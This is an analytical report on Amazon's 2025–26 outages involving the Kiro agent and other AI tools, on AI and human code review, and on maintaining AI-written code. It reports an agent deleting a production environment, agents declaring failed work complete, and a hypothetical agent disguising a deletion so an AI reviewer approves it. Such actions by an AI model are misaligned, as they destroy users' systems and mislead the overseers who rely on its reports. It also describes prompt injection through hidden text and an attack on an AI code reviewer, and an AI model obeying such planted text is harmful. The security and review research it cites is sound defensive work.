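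The firm that He and colleagues studied was not at that extreme, but its reviewers had still fallen behind. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a reviewer's comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent. Approvals without a comment stayed at about half of all pull requests. Together, these figures suggest that people were reading less closely, though an approval without a comment doesn't prove that nobody read the change, since good code may not need one. Pull requests that the firm labelled as AI-authored also took about 20 per cent longer to get from first human review to merge than comparable ones by the same developers.

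Defects didn't visibly increase. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. After merging an AI-authored change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix within two weeks than to open a new feature. These results don't fit the expectation that thinner review quickly leads to more defects. But the researchers acknowledge that their measures miss outages and slow damage to the codebase. An accident like the one at Cost Explorer would also hardly show up among the 196,212 pull requests in their data.

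The volume of AI-generated code also explains little about the December outage because, by the available accounts, the engineers had no second approver who could have been overworked. Volume matters more for Amazon's remedy, since it supports Quinn's objection that peer review needs enough reviewers. Reviewers who are short of time may also start approving changes out of habit.

### Whether AI reviewers can carry the load

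The firm in the study by He and colleagues made up most of the shortfall with AI reviewers, whose coverage rose from about 19 to about 84 per cent of pull requests. Some writers would go further. Monperrus (2026), a researcher at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, argues that agents can serve every stated goal of code review at lower cost and in greater volume. On this view, requiring people to review the code that agents write is a dead end.

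Latent Space's *How to Kill the Code Review* proposes that people review work earlier, checking specifications, plans and acceptance criteria instead of 500-line diffs. Kiro already works roughly this way. On 18 February, the day before the Financial Times published its story, AWS added a specification for bug fixes, which Andersen told TechTarget would help Kiro repair existing software without touching things it shouldn't. According to AWS, such a specification lists the behaviour that must keep working. A line requiring Cost Explorer to stay available might have steered Kiro away from deletion in December, but it would still have been a written instruction to a model, which is what Cornwall calls a suggestion.

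The best current test of AI reviewers supports Monperrus more than Cornwall's warning might suggest. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 1,000 changes to open-source projects, each of which had introduced a bug that people later identified. The reviewers were not told that a bug existed, and they succeeded if any of their top five comments identified it. The best reviewer, which used the model Claude Opus 5, caught 71.9 per cent of the bugs, at an average cost of $2.97 and in about ten minutes per change. At that price, it could review the 24 pull requests from the example above for about $71. The best result with a model from February, when Cornwall was speaking, was 47.7 per cent.

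The same data allow a rough estimate of what human reviewers add. Human reviewers had caught about half of the bugs before the merge, and people found the rest only afterwards. The AI reviewer caught 79.6 per cent of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2 per cent of those they had missed. Using both would catch all of the first half and 64.2 per cent of the second, or 82.1 per cent in total. Adding AI to human review therefore gains about 32 percentage points, while adding human review to AI gains about 10. The even split results from how the researchers collected the bugs, so these numbers don't measure how good human reviewers are in general. In these projects, though, dropping the AI reviewer would probably have let through more bugs than dropping the human one.

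Cornwall's objection looks stronger for the kind of software that Amazon maintains. On two very large private repositories at one company, the AI reviewers' performance dropped by up to 25.5 per cent. Only 23 per cent of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines themselves, compared with 46 per cent in the open-source projects, so the reviewers more often needed knowledge of the wider system to find them. The reviewers also relied on descriptions of the code. In one case, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the description of the change both stated the intended behaviour.

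An AI reviewer that often rejects correct code leaves people to sort through its false alarms. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes *RTLReview-Bench*, a test in which twelve current models judged matched correct and faulty modules of hardware code. All but one missed at most 3.5 per cent of the faulty modules, but the models rejected between 2 and 59 per cent of the correct ones.

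A more technical version of Cornwall's worry is that an AI reviewer may share the blind spots of the AI that wrote the code. Researchers who compared more than 350 language models found that on one set of tests, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, according to *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026). AWS recommends using a different model for review where practical to reduce the risk of shared blind spots, but that may not help much. Yang and colleagues found that pooled reviews from three different models caught slightly fewer bugs than three pooled reviews from one of those models.

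*PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) found a similar resemblance between agents on a harder task, searching entire repositories for bugs. The best agent found only 20.8 per cent of the 2,457 bugs that the maintainers later fixed, even though about 85 per cent of the agents' findings in a checked sample were real bugs. Agents built on different companies' models tended to report the same types of mistake, such as wrong arithmetic, while the maintainers more often fixed code that failed to handle some of the inputs it was meant to support. A second or third agent is therefore a poor substitute for a person who knows how customers use the software.

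It is still unclear how much shared blind spots matter when AI both writes and reviews code. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that they are a serious weakness, but concedes that none of the papers it cites tested that arrangement directly. The tests by Yang and colleagues don't settle the question either, because the code changes they used date back to 2015 and people probably wrote most of them. The 71.9 per cent figure could be too optimistic for a reviewer checking the work of a closely related model.

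Yang and colleagues conclude that AI can review without a person only when a change is narrow and little depends on it. For anything consequential, they want an accountable human to make the final decision. Deleting a production environment is consequential, and an AI reviewer would very likely object if the requesting agent described the deletion accurately. If the agent instead described it as a routine rebuild of a test copy, a reviewer that trusts descriptions might well approve it. However, none of these researchers tested reviewers on commands to a live system.

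## March 2026: retail outages and the reported senior sign-off rule

Amazon's shopping site began a week of serious failures ten days after the company published its reply about Kiro. The Financial Times reported that Amazon would require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior colleagues, which Amazon denied. Much of the coverage treated the outages as a continuation of the Kiro story, although they hit a different part of the company from the one that runs Cost Explorer and, by Amazon's account, involved a different kind of mistake.

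### A week of outages

On 2 March, Amazon customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout. NDTV, relaying Business Insider's account of internal Amazon documents, reports that this led to about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders worldwide. It also says that Amazon Q, the company's older coding assistant, helped trigger the incident.

A much larger outage began at about 2 p.m. Eastern time on 5 March and lasted around six hours. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that complaints on the tracking site Downdetector peaked at about 22,000 and that shoppers described failed checkouts, fluctuating prices and missing order histories. Amazon apologised and blamed "a software code deployment", a release of new or changed code to the live site. According to the internal documents, Amazon lost 6.3 million orders because someone deployed a production change without following the formal documentation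 and approval process.

If those figures are right, the second outage caused more than 50 times as many lost orders as the first. NDTV mentions an AI tool only in connection with the first.

Amazon calls its most severe incidents Sev 1s. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the Financial Times counted four high-severity incidents that week. Far less is public about the other two incidents.

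### The meeting and the briefing note

Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible for the technology behind Amazon's shops, told staff by email that the site's availability "has not been good recently". He promised a "deep dive" at the weekly operations meeting on Tuesday 10 March. Tom's Hardware's *In wake of outage, Amazon calls upon senior engineers to address issues* says attendance was normally optional, but Treadwell asked staff to come. Amazon told reporters that it was a regular meeting and that reviewing the site's availability was normal business. These accounts can both be accurate, since Treadwell could have used a regular meeting for an unusual purpose.

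The Financial Times also saw a briefing note for the meeting. It described a "trend of incidents" in recent months with a "high blast radius", engineers' term for how much breaks when one change goes wrong. The note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the trend's characteristics, and its list of contributing factors included new uses of generative AI "for which best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established".

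Someone removed the reference to AI before the meeting. Tech Brew's *A vibe check for AI coding* credits CNBC with discovering this, while Roytburg credits the Financial Times and says the newspaper viewed both versions. Neither explains the deletion. Amazon may have wanted to keep an embarrassing admission from spreading, or someone may have checked the incidents and found that the line overstated AI's role. The first version shows that someone preparing the meeting thought AI was a factor, but this is weaker evidence than a finished investigation.

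### How the retail outages joined the Kiro story

The Financial Times article also mentioned the Kiro outage, but introduced it with the word "separately". Other writers were less careful. Orosz (2026), in *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?*, quotes the passage, including that word, but introduces it by saying Kiro could be causing the retail site's outages. Tech Brew writes that Kiro took down AWS for 13 hours, when it took down one AWS service in part of China. heise's *AI coding tools caused outages at Amazon* describes the six-hour outage and then says AI-generated changes triggered "the problems", which leaves the impression that AI caused the worst of them.

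The qualifications disappeared fastest in summaries. Lukasz Olejnik, a cybersecurity consultant and visiting researcher at King's College London, posted that Amazon was "holding a mandatory meeting about AI breaking its systems", and Elon Musk replied, "Proceed with caution." The incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, includes an entry titled *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026). Its AI-generated summary blames poorly reviewed AI code for outages in both the store and AWS, though the OECD warns readers not to treat the monitor's contents as its official view.

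Having someone experienced read what the AI produced doesn't fit either incident very well as a remedy. The Kiro deletion probably involved no code change to read, and Amazon's account of the March incident doesn't suit that remedy well either. It looked like the obvious fix because the two stories together looked like one failure.

### Amazon's second correction

Amazon published that account on 11 March, in its second post correcting the Financial Times. The company said that the outages were unrelated, that they affected only its retail systems, and that none involved AI-written code. It said just one involved AI tools, and in that case an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon also said the newspaper had corrected some of its first claims, but didn't specify which.

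Amazon's count of one AI-related incident covers only the outages reviewed at the meeting, all from a single week. The briefing note described a trend that went back to the third quarter of 2025, according to NDTV and Roytburg. The post does not refute the note, because there could have been several AI-related incidents in the preceding months.

The post is less convincing when it says that the cause of the one incident was "unrelated to AI". The engineer acted on advice from an AI tool, so AI was part of the cause in any ordinary sense. Amazon presumably means that the more important fault lay elsewhere, because it adds that its systems let a user error have "broader impact than it should have". This resembles its explanation of the December outage. Amazon may well be right to make limiting the reach of errors an engineering priority, but its account leaves out where the mistake came from,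 and Quinn thought it a poor defence.

Amazon has also changed "an agent" to "an AI tool" in the post. Roytburg, writing the day after it appeared, quotes it as attributing the incident to advice that "an agent" inferred, while the version on Amazon's site has "an AI tool". The new wording associates the incident less closely with agents like Kiro. It may also be more accurate, since the software in this case seems only to have given advice.

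### A person in the loop, with bad information

In December, the engineers let Kiro choose and carry out the repair. In March, an engineer received a recommendation and decided to follow it. The engineer had about as much control as any approval prompt provides, but this did not prevent the outage, apparently because they had no reason to refuse.

Amazon has not said what the advice was, so this example is hypothetical. An old wiki page lists a separate delivery-estimate setting for each country's shop, but Amazon has since merged them into one global setting. An engineer asks an AI tool how to correct the estimates in Spain. The tool reads the page and recommends changing the setting, adding that this will affect only Spain. The engineer makes the change, and delivery estimates become wrong in every country.

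An approval prompt would add nothing, because the engineer is already making the change themselves. A narrow role would help only if it limited the engineer to Spain, which is difficult when a single setting applies globally. A colleague reviewing the change would see one altered value and a sensible explanation. They would catch the mistake if they happened to know about the merger, or if they asked where the advice came from and noticed how old the page was.

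A gradual release is the surest protection in this example. Amazon could apply the new value to a small share of orders, watch the delivery estimates, and reverse the change when they went wrong. John Callery-Coyne, a co-founder of the software company ReflexAI, made a similar recommendation in IT Brew, saying that teams need logging and monitoring good enough to detect odd behaviour quickly and roll back. A gradual release doesn't depend on anyone recognising the bad advice beforehand. It also limits how far an error spreads, which is the fault Amazon itself identified.

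An engineer who read the wiki directly might have noticed an old date or an unfamiliar system name, clues that an AI tool's answer can leave out. Amazon's word "inferred" also suggests that the page did not state the advice outright, so the tool may have drawn a conclusion that a person reading the same page would not have drawn. Amazon could still argue, possibly correctly, that the wiki would have misled an engineer who read it without AI.

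### Whether Amazon introduced the rule

The disputed rule comes from Treadwell's briefing note. According to the Financial Times passage that Orosz quotes, any AI-assisted change by a junior or mid-level engineer would need approval from someone more senior. This is the newspaper's summary, and the note's exact wording on this point is not public. According to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, Amazon had always had ordinary code reviews, but a separate approval requirement for AI-assisted work would have been new.

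Amazon says it introduced no such requirement. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, reports the company's position that junior and mid-level engineers do not need senior approval for AI-assisted changes. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* gives a narrower denial, that they do not need it for "every" such change. That wording would allow a rule covering some of these changes, but the magazine was paraphrasing, so "every" may not be Amazon's word.

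The rule may have been a plan that Amazon dropped or changed. Treadwell's email promised "short immediate term initiatives", and Rogelberg describes the sign-off as one of the guardrails Amazon would introduce at the meeting. The newspaper saw the note before the meeting, and Amazon issued its written denial the day after the meeting. The newspaper probably didn't invent the rule, since it was working from the note and Amazon's post does not dispute the note's other reported contents. Still, there is no good evidence that engineers ever had to follow the rule. *Governing AI Agents*, an analysis from Wharton's Accountable AI Lab, goes too far in stating as fact that Amazon introduced the additional senior reviews.

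### The 90-day reset

A different set of restrictions is better documented. Business Insider obtained a document in which Treadwell announced "temporary safety practices" that would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the shopping site. NDTV relays the details. The rules would apply for 90 days to about 335 "Tier-1" systems, whose failure can directly affect customers. Engineers had to have two people review their work before making a change, record the change in an internal documentation and approval tool, and use an automated system that enforces Amazon's central reliability rules.

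The reset helps reconcile the newspaper's report with Amazon's denial. As described, the two-reviewer rule applied to any change to the 335 systems, regardless of who made it or whether they had used AI. Amazon could therefore say that it had not singled out engineers who use AI tools, even though those engineers would need more approvals to change these systems. Amazon's post did not disclose that the company was tightening its reviews.

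The reset also fits the known outages better than the reported sign-off rule does. The 5 March outage, by far the more damaging of the two with published figures, followed a change that had bypassed the approval process. A rule about AI-assisted changes would have applied only if AI had been involved, and the internal documents, as relayed, contain no statement that it was. Even a two-reviewer rule works only if the release system blocks changes that lack the approvals, since a person who can skip one approval can presumably skip two. The tool and the automated checks are therefore at least as important as the second reviewer.

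Treadwell also promised "more durable solutions", combining "deterministic and agentic safeguards". Only the deterministic ones would be hard boundaries in Cornwall's sense.

If the 90 days began when the reports appeared, they ended in early June. There seems to be no public account of whether Amazon then lifted the restrictions, extended them or made some permanent. Amazon could have used the reset as an experiment, comparing its Tier-1 systems with less critical ones before and during the 90 days, and published how many incidents the extra reviews prevented and how much they slowed engineers.

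By October, Amazon's senior engineers were still reluctant to set written rules for using AI. In a memo to the company's developers, published by Terkowitz (2026) in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, they predicted that any definition of good AI-powered engineering "will likely look antiquated by this time next year". They chose instead to judge engineers by long-term results, which gives little guidance to someone deciding now whether a change needs a second reviewer.

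### What a senior engineer might catch

The sign-off rule has a reasonable argument behind it, whether or not Amazon adopted it. Experienced engineers know things about a live system that its code and documentation don't record. Spiros Xanthos, the chief executive of Resolve AI, told IT Brew that they develop an intuition for how a system behaves in production, while models look mainly at the code. In the Spanish example, a senior engineer might remember that the settings had been merged. Brent Ellis, an analyst at Forrester, told Tech Brew that people act with an understanding of what they should and should not do, whereas an AI uses whatever resources it can reach to achieve its goal.

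Wharton makes the most direct case for senior review. It argues that language models predict text without understanding cause and effect, so they cannot reliably foresee what their advice will do to a business. Part of its evidence is that leading models solved fewer than half the problems on a hard coding test, but such figures go out of date quickly. The wiki incident is relevant whatever the test scores are, because a much more capable model could make the same mistake if the outdated page were its only information.

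Wharton's proposed remedy is also better designed than the rule attributed to Amazon. It would require senior review only where a change affects something critical, such as revenue or legal compliance, and it would cover changes that AI merely suggested. A rule limited to AI-generated code would have missed the wiki incident.

But a rule that covers suggestions is hard to enforce. When an engineer asks an AI tool a question and then types the change by hand, nothing in the change shows that AI was involved, so the reviewer would have to rely on the engineer to say so. Engineers have a reason to keep quiet if disclosing AI use means waiting for a senior colleague, and those who use AI all day may not remember which ideas came from it.

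Seniority is also a doubtful basis for the rule. Orosz suggests that less experienced engineers may have trusted AI output too much, which would explain a rule aimed at them, but Amazon's post refers only to "an engineer". Gizmodo's account of the December outage implies that the engineer involved had more access than lower-ranking staff. If so, a rule for junior and mid-level engineers might not have covered the person using Kiro.

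*Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) offers a simpler principle: "Tier by risk, not by author." A small configuration change might need only an automated check and a glance, while a change to a payment system would get tests, two different AI reviewers, a security review and a person who owns the system. This is closer to Amazon's reset than to the reported sign-off. However, someone must judge the risk before the review starts, and in the Spanish example the change looked small to everybody. Classifying whole systems in advance, as Amazon did with Tier-1, partly avoids that problem.

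Osmani also notes that an agent may weigh several options before it produces a change, but its reasoning usually disappears afterwards, so the reviewer of AI-assisted work often has to work out the purpose from the result. He would have agents record what they were trying to do and what they ruled out. If that record also named the sources, a reviewer in the wiki case would have had something to check. Wharton likewise recommends making agents cite up-to-date sources. Both proposals would help junior reviewers too, which suggests that the information may matter more than the reviewer's rank.

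### Speed and the supply of reviewers

Olejnik told Rogelberg that AI lets engineers produce more code faster, which can disrupt the ways a company writes, checks and releases it. He objected to "speed for its own sake", not to the use of AI, which he considered unstoppable. A sign-off rule would slow things down, but the delay is useful only if the senior engineer spends it examining the change. If a request sits in a queue for two days and is then approved in ten seconds, the change is released later but is no safer.

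How closely senior engineers could review changes depends on how many they receive. Suppose a senior engineer supervises five colleagues who each open 44 changes a month, the average that He and colleagues found at the firm they studied. At the earlier assumption of about 28 minutes per review, reading every change would take about 103 hours, or roughly two-thirds of a working month. A blanket rule would therefore have senior engineers spend most of their time reviewing, the shift away from building that The Decoder expected. If only a tenth of the changes affected critical systems and needed this review, it would take about ten hours.

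Amazon had also cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026, according to Roytburg, who describes the October cuts as mostly middle managers. The totals don't separate out senior engineers, so we can't conclude from them that Amazon lacked reviewers. Developers told the Financial Times they had seen more critical incidents since the job cuts, but Amazon denied a connection, according to heise. Even with its previous workforce, Amazon would have needed many extra hours for a blanket sign-off rule.

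Reviewers without enough time may approve changes more quickly. In *The Pulse*, Orosz relays anecdotes from developers whose colleagues approve a change whenever the AI reviewer has no real comments, while those who still read carefully feel overloaded. Osmani cites broader data from Faros AI, which tracked 22,000 developers. As teams moved from low to high AI use, their median review time rose by about 440 per cent, and the number of changes merged without any review rose by 31 per cent. Osmani acknowledges that Faros sells products in this market, and teams that adopt AI heavily may also be changing in other ways. Still, the figures are consistent with the lighter reviewing that He and colleagues measured.

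Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, told Tech Brew that the standard for AI code is the human error rate. By that standard, a sign-off rule for AI-assisted work makes sense only if that work fails more often than other work or does more damage when it fails. Amazon presumably has the records to check this. Damage figures are public for only two of the outages, and the one with no reported link to AI was much worse.

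## March 2026: Gary Marcus on maintaining AI-written code

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has written about the flaws of neural networks since 1992, saw the Financial Times report on Amazon's engineering meeting as a sign that a problem he had predicted was arriving. In a short blog post, he reproduced the newspaper's headline, which called the outages "AI-related", and repeated a point most programmers would agree with, that debugging code is harder than writing it and maintaining it "a year or a decade later" is harder still. He accepts that AI may come to write most code, but he expects that people will have to "fix the mess" for a long time.

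The post is a response to the March report and does not name Kiro. The disputes over December and March were about whether someone could have stopped a harmful change before it took effect. Marcus is worried about code that works at first but causes trouble later, when somebody has to alter it. A reviewer can reasonably approve such code because the tests pass and the diff looks fine.

### The earlier warnings

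Marcus writes that he gave this warning a year earlier. He probably means *Decoding (and debunking) Hard Fork's Kevin Roose* (2025), his critique of a New York Times columnist who had written about vibe coding, which means building software by describing it to an AI and accepting the code it produces. In a follow-up, Marcus summarised one of the critique's core claims, that debugging is hard, is a big part of coders' work, and is "not about to be replaced". He also quoted the DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, who warned that a 1 per cent error rate compounds over a plan of 5,000 steps.

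His other warnings were about security. In October 2024 he compared language models to Swiss cheese. In August 2025 he and Nathan Hamiel, a research director at Kudelski Security, published *LLMs + Coding Agents = Security Nightmare*. It described how attackers can hide instructions in material that a coding agent reads, for example in white text on a white background. The developer sees nothing unusual, but the agent may carry out the instructions with whatever access it has.

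Attackers can exploit AI reviewers too. Hamiel and a colleague attacked CodeRabbit, a popular AI code reviewer, by placing a configuration file in a code repository. The file made one of the reviewer's tools run their code, which gave them read and write access to more than a million GitHub repositories. They reported the flaw, and CodeRabbit fixed it. A company that adds an AI reviewer because its people can't keep up therefore also adds a program that reads untrusted text and may have broad permissions.

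Marcus and Hamiel did not expect approval prompts to help much. A developer in a hurry, "which is almost every developer", might approve a malicious change much as people accept terms of service without reading them. They thought the best defence was not to use coding agents at all, but doubted that many developers would resist using them. For those who use agents anyway, they recommended less autonomy, narrower access to files, and a "thorough human check" before an agent installs code. The human check depends on the same hurried developer, so their advice to limit access is more convincing.

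### The benchmark Marcus cites

Marcus cited a study from Sun Yat-sen University and Alibaba as evidence that AI struggles with maintenance. He quoted a summary by Chris Laub, who wrote on X that Alibaba tested 18 AI coding agents on 100 real codebases, "spanning 233 days each", and that the agents "failed spectacularly".

Each task in *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) starts from an old version of an open-source Python project and aims for a later one. The developers had taken an average of 233 days and 71 commits, or saved changes, to get from one to the other. An "architect" agent looks at which of the later version's tests still fail and writes up to five requirements. A "programmer" agent then changes the code, the tests run again, and the cycle repeats for up to 20 rounds. Each round builds on the code from the previous one, so a bad early decision can make later changes harder.

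The scoring is easiest to follow with invented numbers. Suppose that the old version passes 100 tests and the later one passes 150. If the agents' code passes 140 after some round, they have closed 40 of the 50 missing tests and score 0.8 for that round. If it passes only 80, they have lost a fifth of what worked at the start and score −0.2. The main measure, EvoScore, is a weighted average of the scores a₁ to aₙ over n rounds:

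EvoScore = (γa₁ + γ²a₂ + … + γⁿaₙ) / (γ + γ² + … + γⁿ)

When γ is 1, all rounds count equally, and a higher γ gives more weight to later rounds. Two pairs of agents that score 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 both average 0.6 when γ is 1. When γ is 2, the declining pair gets 0.51 and the improving pair gets 0.69.

Chen and colleagues also counted regressions, tests that passed before a change and failed after it. Most models avoided them in fewer than a quarter of the tasks. Only two, both from Anthropic's Claude Opus series, did so in more than half. Most models also finished fewer than half of the tasks.

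Laub's numbers are roughly right. The first version of the study covered 18 models and a revised version covers 20, but "18 agents" is imprecise because these are language models run mostly in one agent program. The 100 tasks come from 68 repositories, and 233 days is an average.

His description of what happened is less accurate. He wrote that AI collapses when "maintaining code for 8 months without breaking everything", but no agent maintained code for eight months. The agents had at most 20 rounds to make changes that had taken people that long, and no customers were using the software. A task also no longer counted as free of regressions if one test broke at any point, even if the agents fixed it in the next round. The prompts also prohibited both agents from running tests, which a human programmer would normally do before handing work over. The agents would probably have avoided some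 of the regressions if they had been allowed to check their work.

Another weakness of EvoScore as a measure of maintainability is that a model that is good at programming will pass more tests in every round, even if its code is hard for others to work on. A low score could therefore mean either that the agents left messy code or that the remaining requirements were hard.

Marcus grants that "some of the latest systems have done better than earlier ones". In the study, newer models always scored higher than older ones from the same company, and the gains were larger among models released in 2026. But he objects that even a few errors can be deadly in critical systems. He is also less hostile to coding agents than the post suggests. In a later post, *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he argued that Anthropic's Claude Code was that advance because it combines a language model with conventional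 hand-written logic.

### Long-term maintenance in late 2026

The benchmark has grown since Marcus wrote. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026) used a published release with 226 tasks. The best figures for recent models come from a harder test, which Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) describe in *Multi-step SWE*. It has 69 tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 large requests on one codebase, such as updating a Lua interpreter to support successive versions of the language. Each request starts from the code the agent left after the previous one.

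Claude Opus 5.5, the best of nine models, passed 56.8 per cent of the individual steps but completed only 18.5 per cent of its attempts at whole tasks. On 38 of the tasks, every attempt by every model failed. A task counts as solved only if every step passes every check, and in the tasks about speed, the agent also has to beat the reference solution.

Hassabis's point about compounding errors partly applies here. If Opus had a 56.8 per cent chance of passing each step, independent of the others, it would complete an eight-step task about 1 per cent of the time. It did far better because successes clustered together. Across all the models, agents passed 70.2 per cent of steps after a pass and 14.1 per cent after a failure. Faulty early code could explain the difference, but so could some tasks being hard throughout. Zeng and colleagues leave the experiment to separate these explanations for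 future work.

Their findings about how agents report on their own work matter more for human reviewers. In 52 per cent of failed steps, the agent declared the step complete and mentioned no problem. Opus 5.5 was more reliable than most, but 26 per cent of the steps it reported this way had failed. Agents mostly stopped with time left, often after passing the public tests or tests they had written themselves. An agent that has misread the specification will write tests that its faulty code passes. A reviewer short of time who relied on the agent's summary would approve a good deal of broken work.

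Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, ran an experiment much closer to Marcus's claim. They took sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects and gave agents each later task twice, once on top of the developers' earlier work and once on top of the agent's own. Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer of the new tasks when building on their own work. When the tests for earlier tasks also had to pass, success dropped from 33.6 to 19.6 per cent.

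Nearly all of that disadvantage came from functions that were already broken. In about two-thirds of cases, the agent's earlier work was failing tests before the next task began, and the next agent almost never repaired it. In one example, an agent wrote faulty logic for splitting text into lines, then reused it in the next task and failed, although it solved the same task when it started from the developers' code. When the agent's earlier work passed its tests, agents succeeded 56.6 per cent of the time on their own code and 54.3 per cent on the developers', a difference small enough to be due to chance.

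If the damage lies mostly in broken behaviour, a company can find much of it with thorough tests, and its reviewers don't have to predict how hard each piece of code will be to maintain later. But the changes were small, with a median of 17 lines in the developers' versions, and three changes in a row can't reveal a decline that takes years. The agents also couldn't see the tests they were failing.

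An earlier experiment points the other way. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) removed the working parts of functions from real projects and had agents rewrite them. They kept only the rewrites that passed the existing tests, then asked an agent to fix the next real issue. Agents mostly did worse on agent-written code than on the original, by up to 13.1 percentage points. The clearest signs of trouble were small differences in how the code checked inputs and handled errors, while standard complexity measures generally explained little.

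The two results are hard to reconcile fully. Patel and colleagues used older models, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, so the problem may be smaller now. The comparison may also have unfairly favored the original code, because the developers wrote the next fix and its tests with that code in front of them.

Neither experiment had people maintain the agents' code. Patel and colleagues considered doing this but decided it would require recruiting too many developers. Marcus's prediction that humans will repair the mess has therefore had little direct testing.

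*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) provides the nearest field evidence. It uses the same 33,596 pull requests by agents as Duma and colleagues and follows the merged ones for 90 days. None of the five agents' code needed more follow-up work, relative to its size, than people's code. Developers later undid 6.1 per cent of the changes from OpenAI's Codex, 14.5 per cent of those from the agent Devin and 11.5 per cent of people's changes. However, people may give agents the easier jobs, and the changes date from before August 2025. Ninety days is also much shorter than the year or decade that Marcus has in mind.

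Developers' impressions are closer to his view. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) reports that the main bottleneck has moved from writing code to debugging, understanding and maintaining it. Undo, which commissioned the survey, sells AI tools for finding the causes of failures, so it benefits from that finding.

### Whether Amazon's outages fit

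Marcus writes that Amazon "is discovering in the real-world" how much a few errors can cost. That may be true of errors in general, but nothing in the public record connects any of Amazon's outages to the difficulty of maintaining AI-written code.

Marcus's claim is about code that AI has written. The deletion Kiro carried out in December could be called failed maintenance, since the agent seems to have been repairing a service, but nobody has reported who wrote the code behind Cost Explorer or whether it was hard to work on. In the March wiki incident, a page of documentation had gone unmaintained, and Amazon says none of that week's outages involved AI-written code.

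Amazon's internal records could still prove Marcus right if they show, for instance, that engineers traced a failure to code that an agent had written months earlier, or spent hours trying to understand such code while the site was down. Without such evidence, the outages don't support the maintenance argument.

The August 2025 essay fits the December outage much better. Marcus and Hamiel warned that developers give agents "considerable authority" and wide access, and noted that several vibe coders had already lost databases because the models were unreliable, with no attacker involved. Their advice to restrict permissions addresses the fault that Amazon later admitted.

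### When review passes and nobody understands

Frank Ginac, the chief AI officer of the software company TalentGuard, offers a more careful version of Marcus's worry. Ginac (2026), in *Epistemological Debt*, defines the term as the share of a system's behaviour that no maintainer can currently explain. He builds on the computer scientist Peter Naur, who argued in 1985 that programmers can explain, change and diagnose their program because they carry a theory of it in their heads, which the code alone does not contain.

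The theory can be missing because nobody ever formed it. An engineer new to a system pastes an error into a chatbot, accepts the fix, and repeats this with each new error until the code works, without learning how it works. The theory can also go out of date. Ginac imagines an engineer who designed a payment service's retry logic, which tries again when a payment doesn't go through. Every payment carries a key, and her check refuses a second charge with the same key. Over six months, AI-generated changes rework the retry path. She reviews and approves each one, and every test passes.

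Then customers start seeing duplicate charges. Because she knows the old system, she goes straight to her check, but it is working as she designed it. One of the changes moved the point at which the service creates the key, so each retry now arrives with a new key and looks like a new payment.

To distinguish this from the problem of a tired or hurried reviewer, Ginac proposes telling the engineer to check again carefully. If she then finds the fault, she hadn't been paying attention. If she still can't find it, her understanding is out of date, and more time for each review wouldn't have been enough. He argues that reviewing a change is not the same as working it out, so even a company with plenty of conscientious reviewers could stop understanding its own systems.

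The payment story is invented. A test could have caught the fault by checking that one purchase never produces two charges, however many times the service retries. Ginac recommends such tests as a safeguard, but someone still has to know the system well enough to think of the rule to test.

A reader commenting under Marcus's post asked, sarcastically, why anyone would debug ten-year-old code when AI could write a new version in a couple of hours. Ginac's argument against this is that a rewrite produces more code that nobody understands. That may not matter while the software works, but it becomes a problem when the software fails in a way that neither the tests nor the AI can explain.

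The evidence for his two mechanisms is uneven. Shen and Tamkin found that developers who learned an unfamiliar programming library with AI help understood it less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. Shen, a researcher at Anthropic, told Scientific American that the goal should be to use AI to deepen cognitive effort, not to avoid it. As evidence that experienced engineers' knowledge goes out of date, Ginac cites only a study in which developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. He acknowledges that the study measured speed, not knowledge.

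Marcus predicts that, among otherwise similar companies, those that rely more on AI will take longer to find the cause of unfamiliar failures, but no longer to notice them. A study could test this, but nobody has run one. Nobody outside Amazon knows how much of the long Cost Explorer outage was spent on diagnosis, so it is unclear whether that outage fits the prediction.

Amazon has published one figure that seems relevant to what its reviewers do. In August 2024 it said that Amazon Q Developer had helped move tens of thousands of its applications to a newer version of Java, and that developers had shipped 79 per cent of the agent's code reviews without further changes. Ginac points out that the figure is Amazon's own and unaudited, and that it does not measure what the reviewers understood. Developers may have made no changes because the code was correct.

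The 79 per cent doesn't prove either rubber-stamping or quality, because a reviewer who understood the change and one who barely looked would leave the same record. Critics also have to allow for the many repetitive edits in a Java upgrade, which an agent could easily get right. Amazon could learn more by planting faults in a sample of changes and counting how many the reviewers caught, or by asking reviewers to predict what a change would do before they approved it.

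Ginac uses Amazon's outages only as an illustration and says that other readings fit the facts equally well. He observes that the company's two announced remedies, peer review for production access and a corrected wiki, limit risk but don't show whether anyone understood the system that failed. The engineer in December was wrong about their own permissions, a mistake similar to the payment engineer's, but nobody has reported that AI had altered those permissions.

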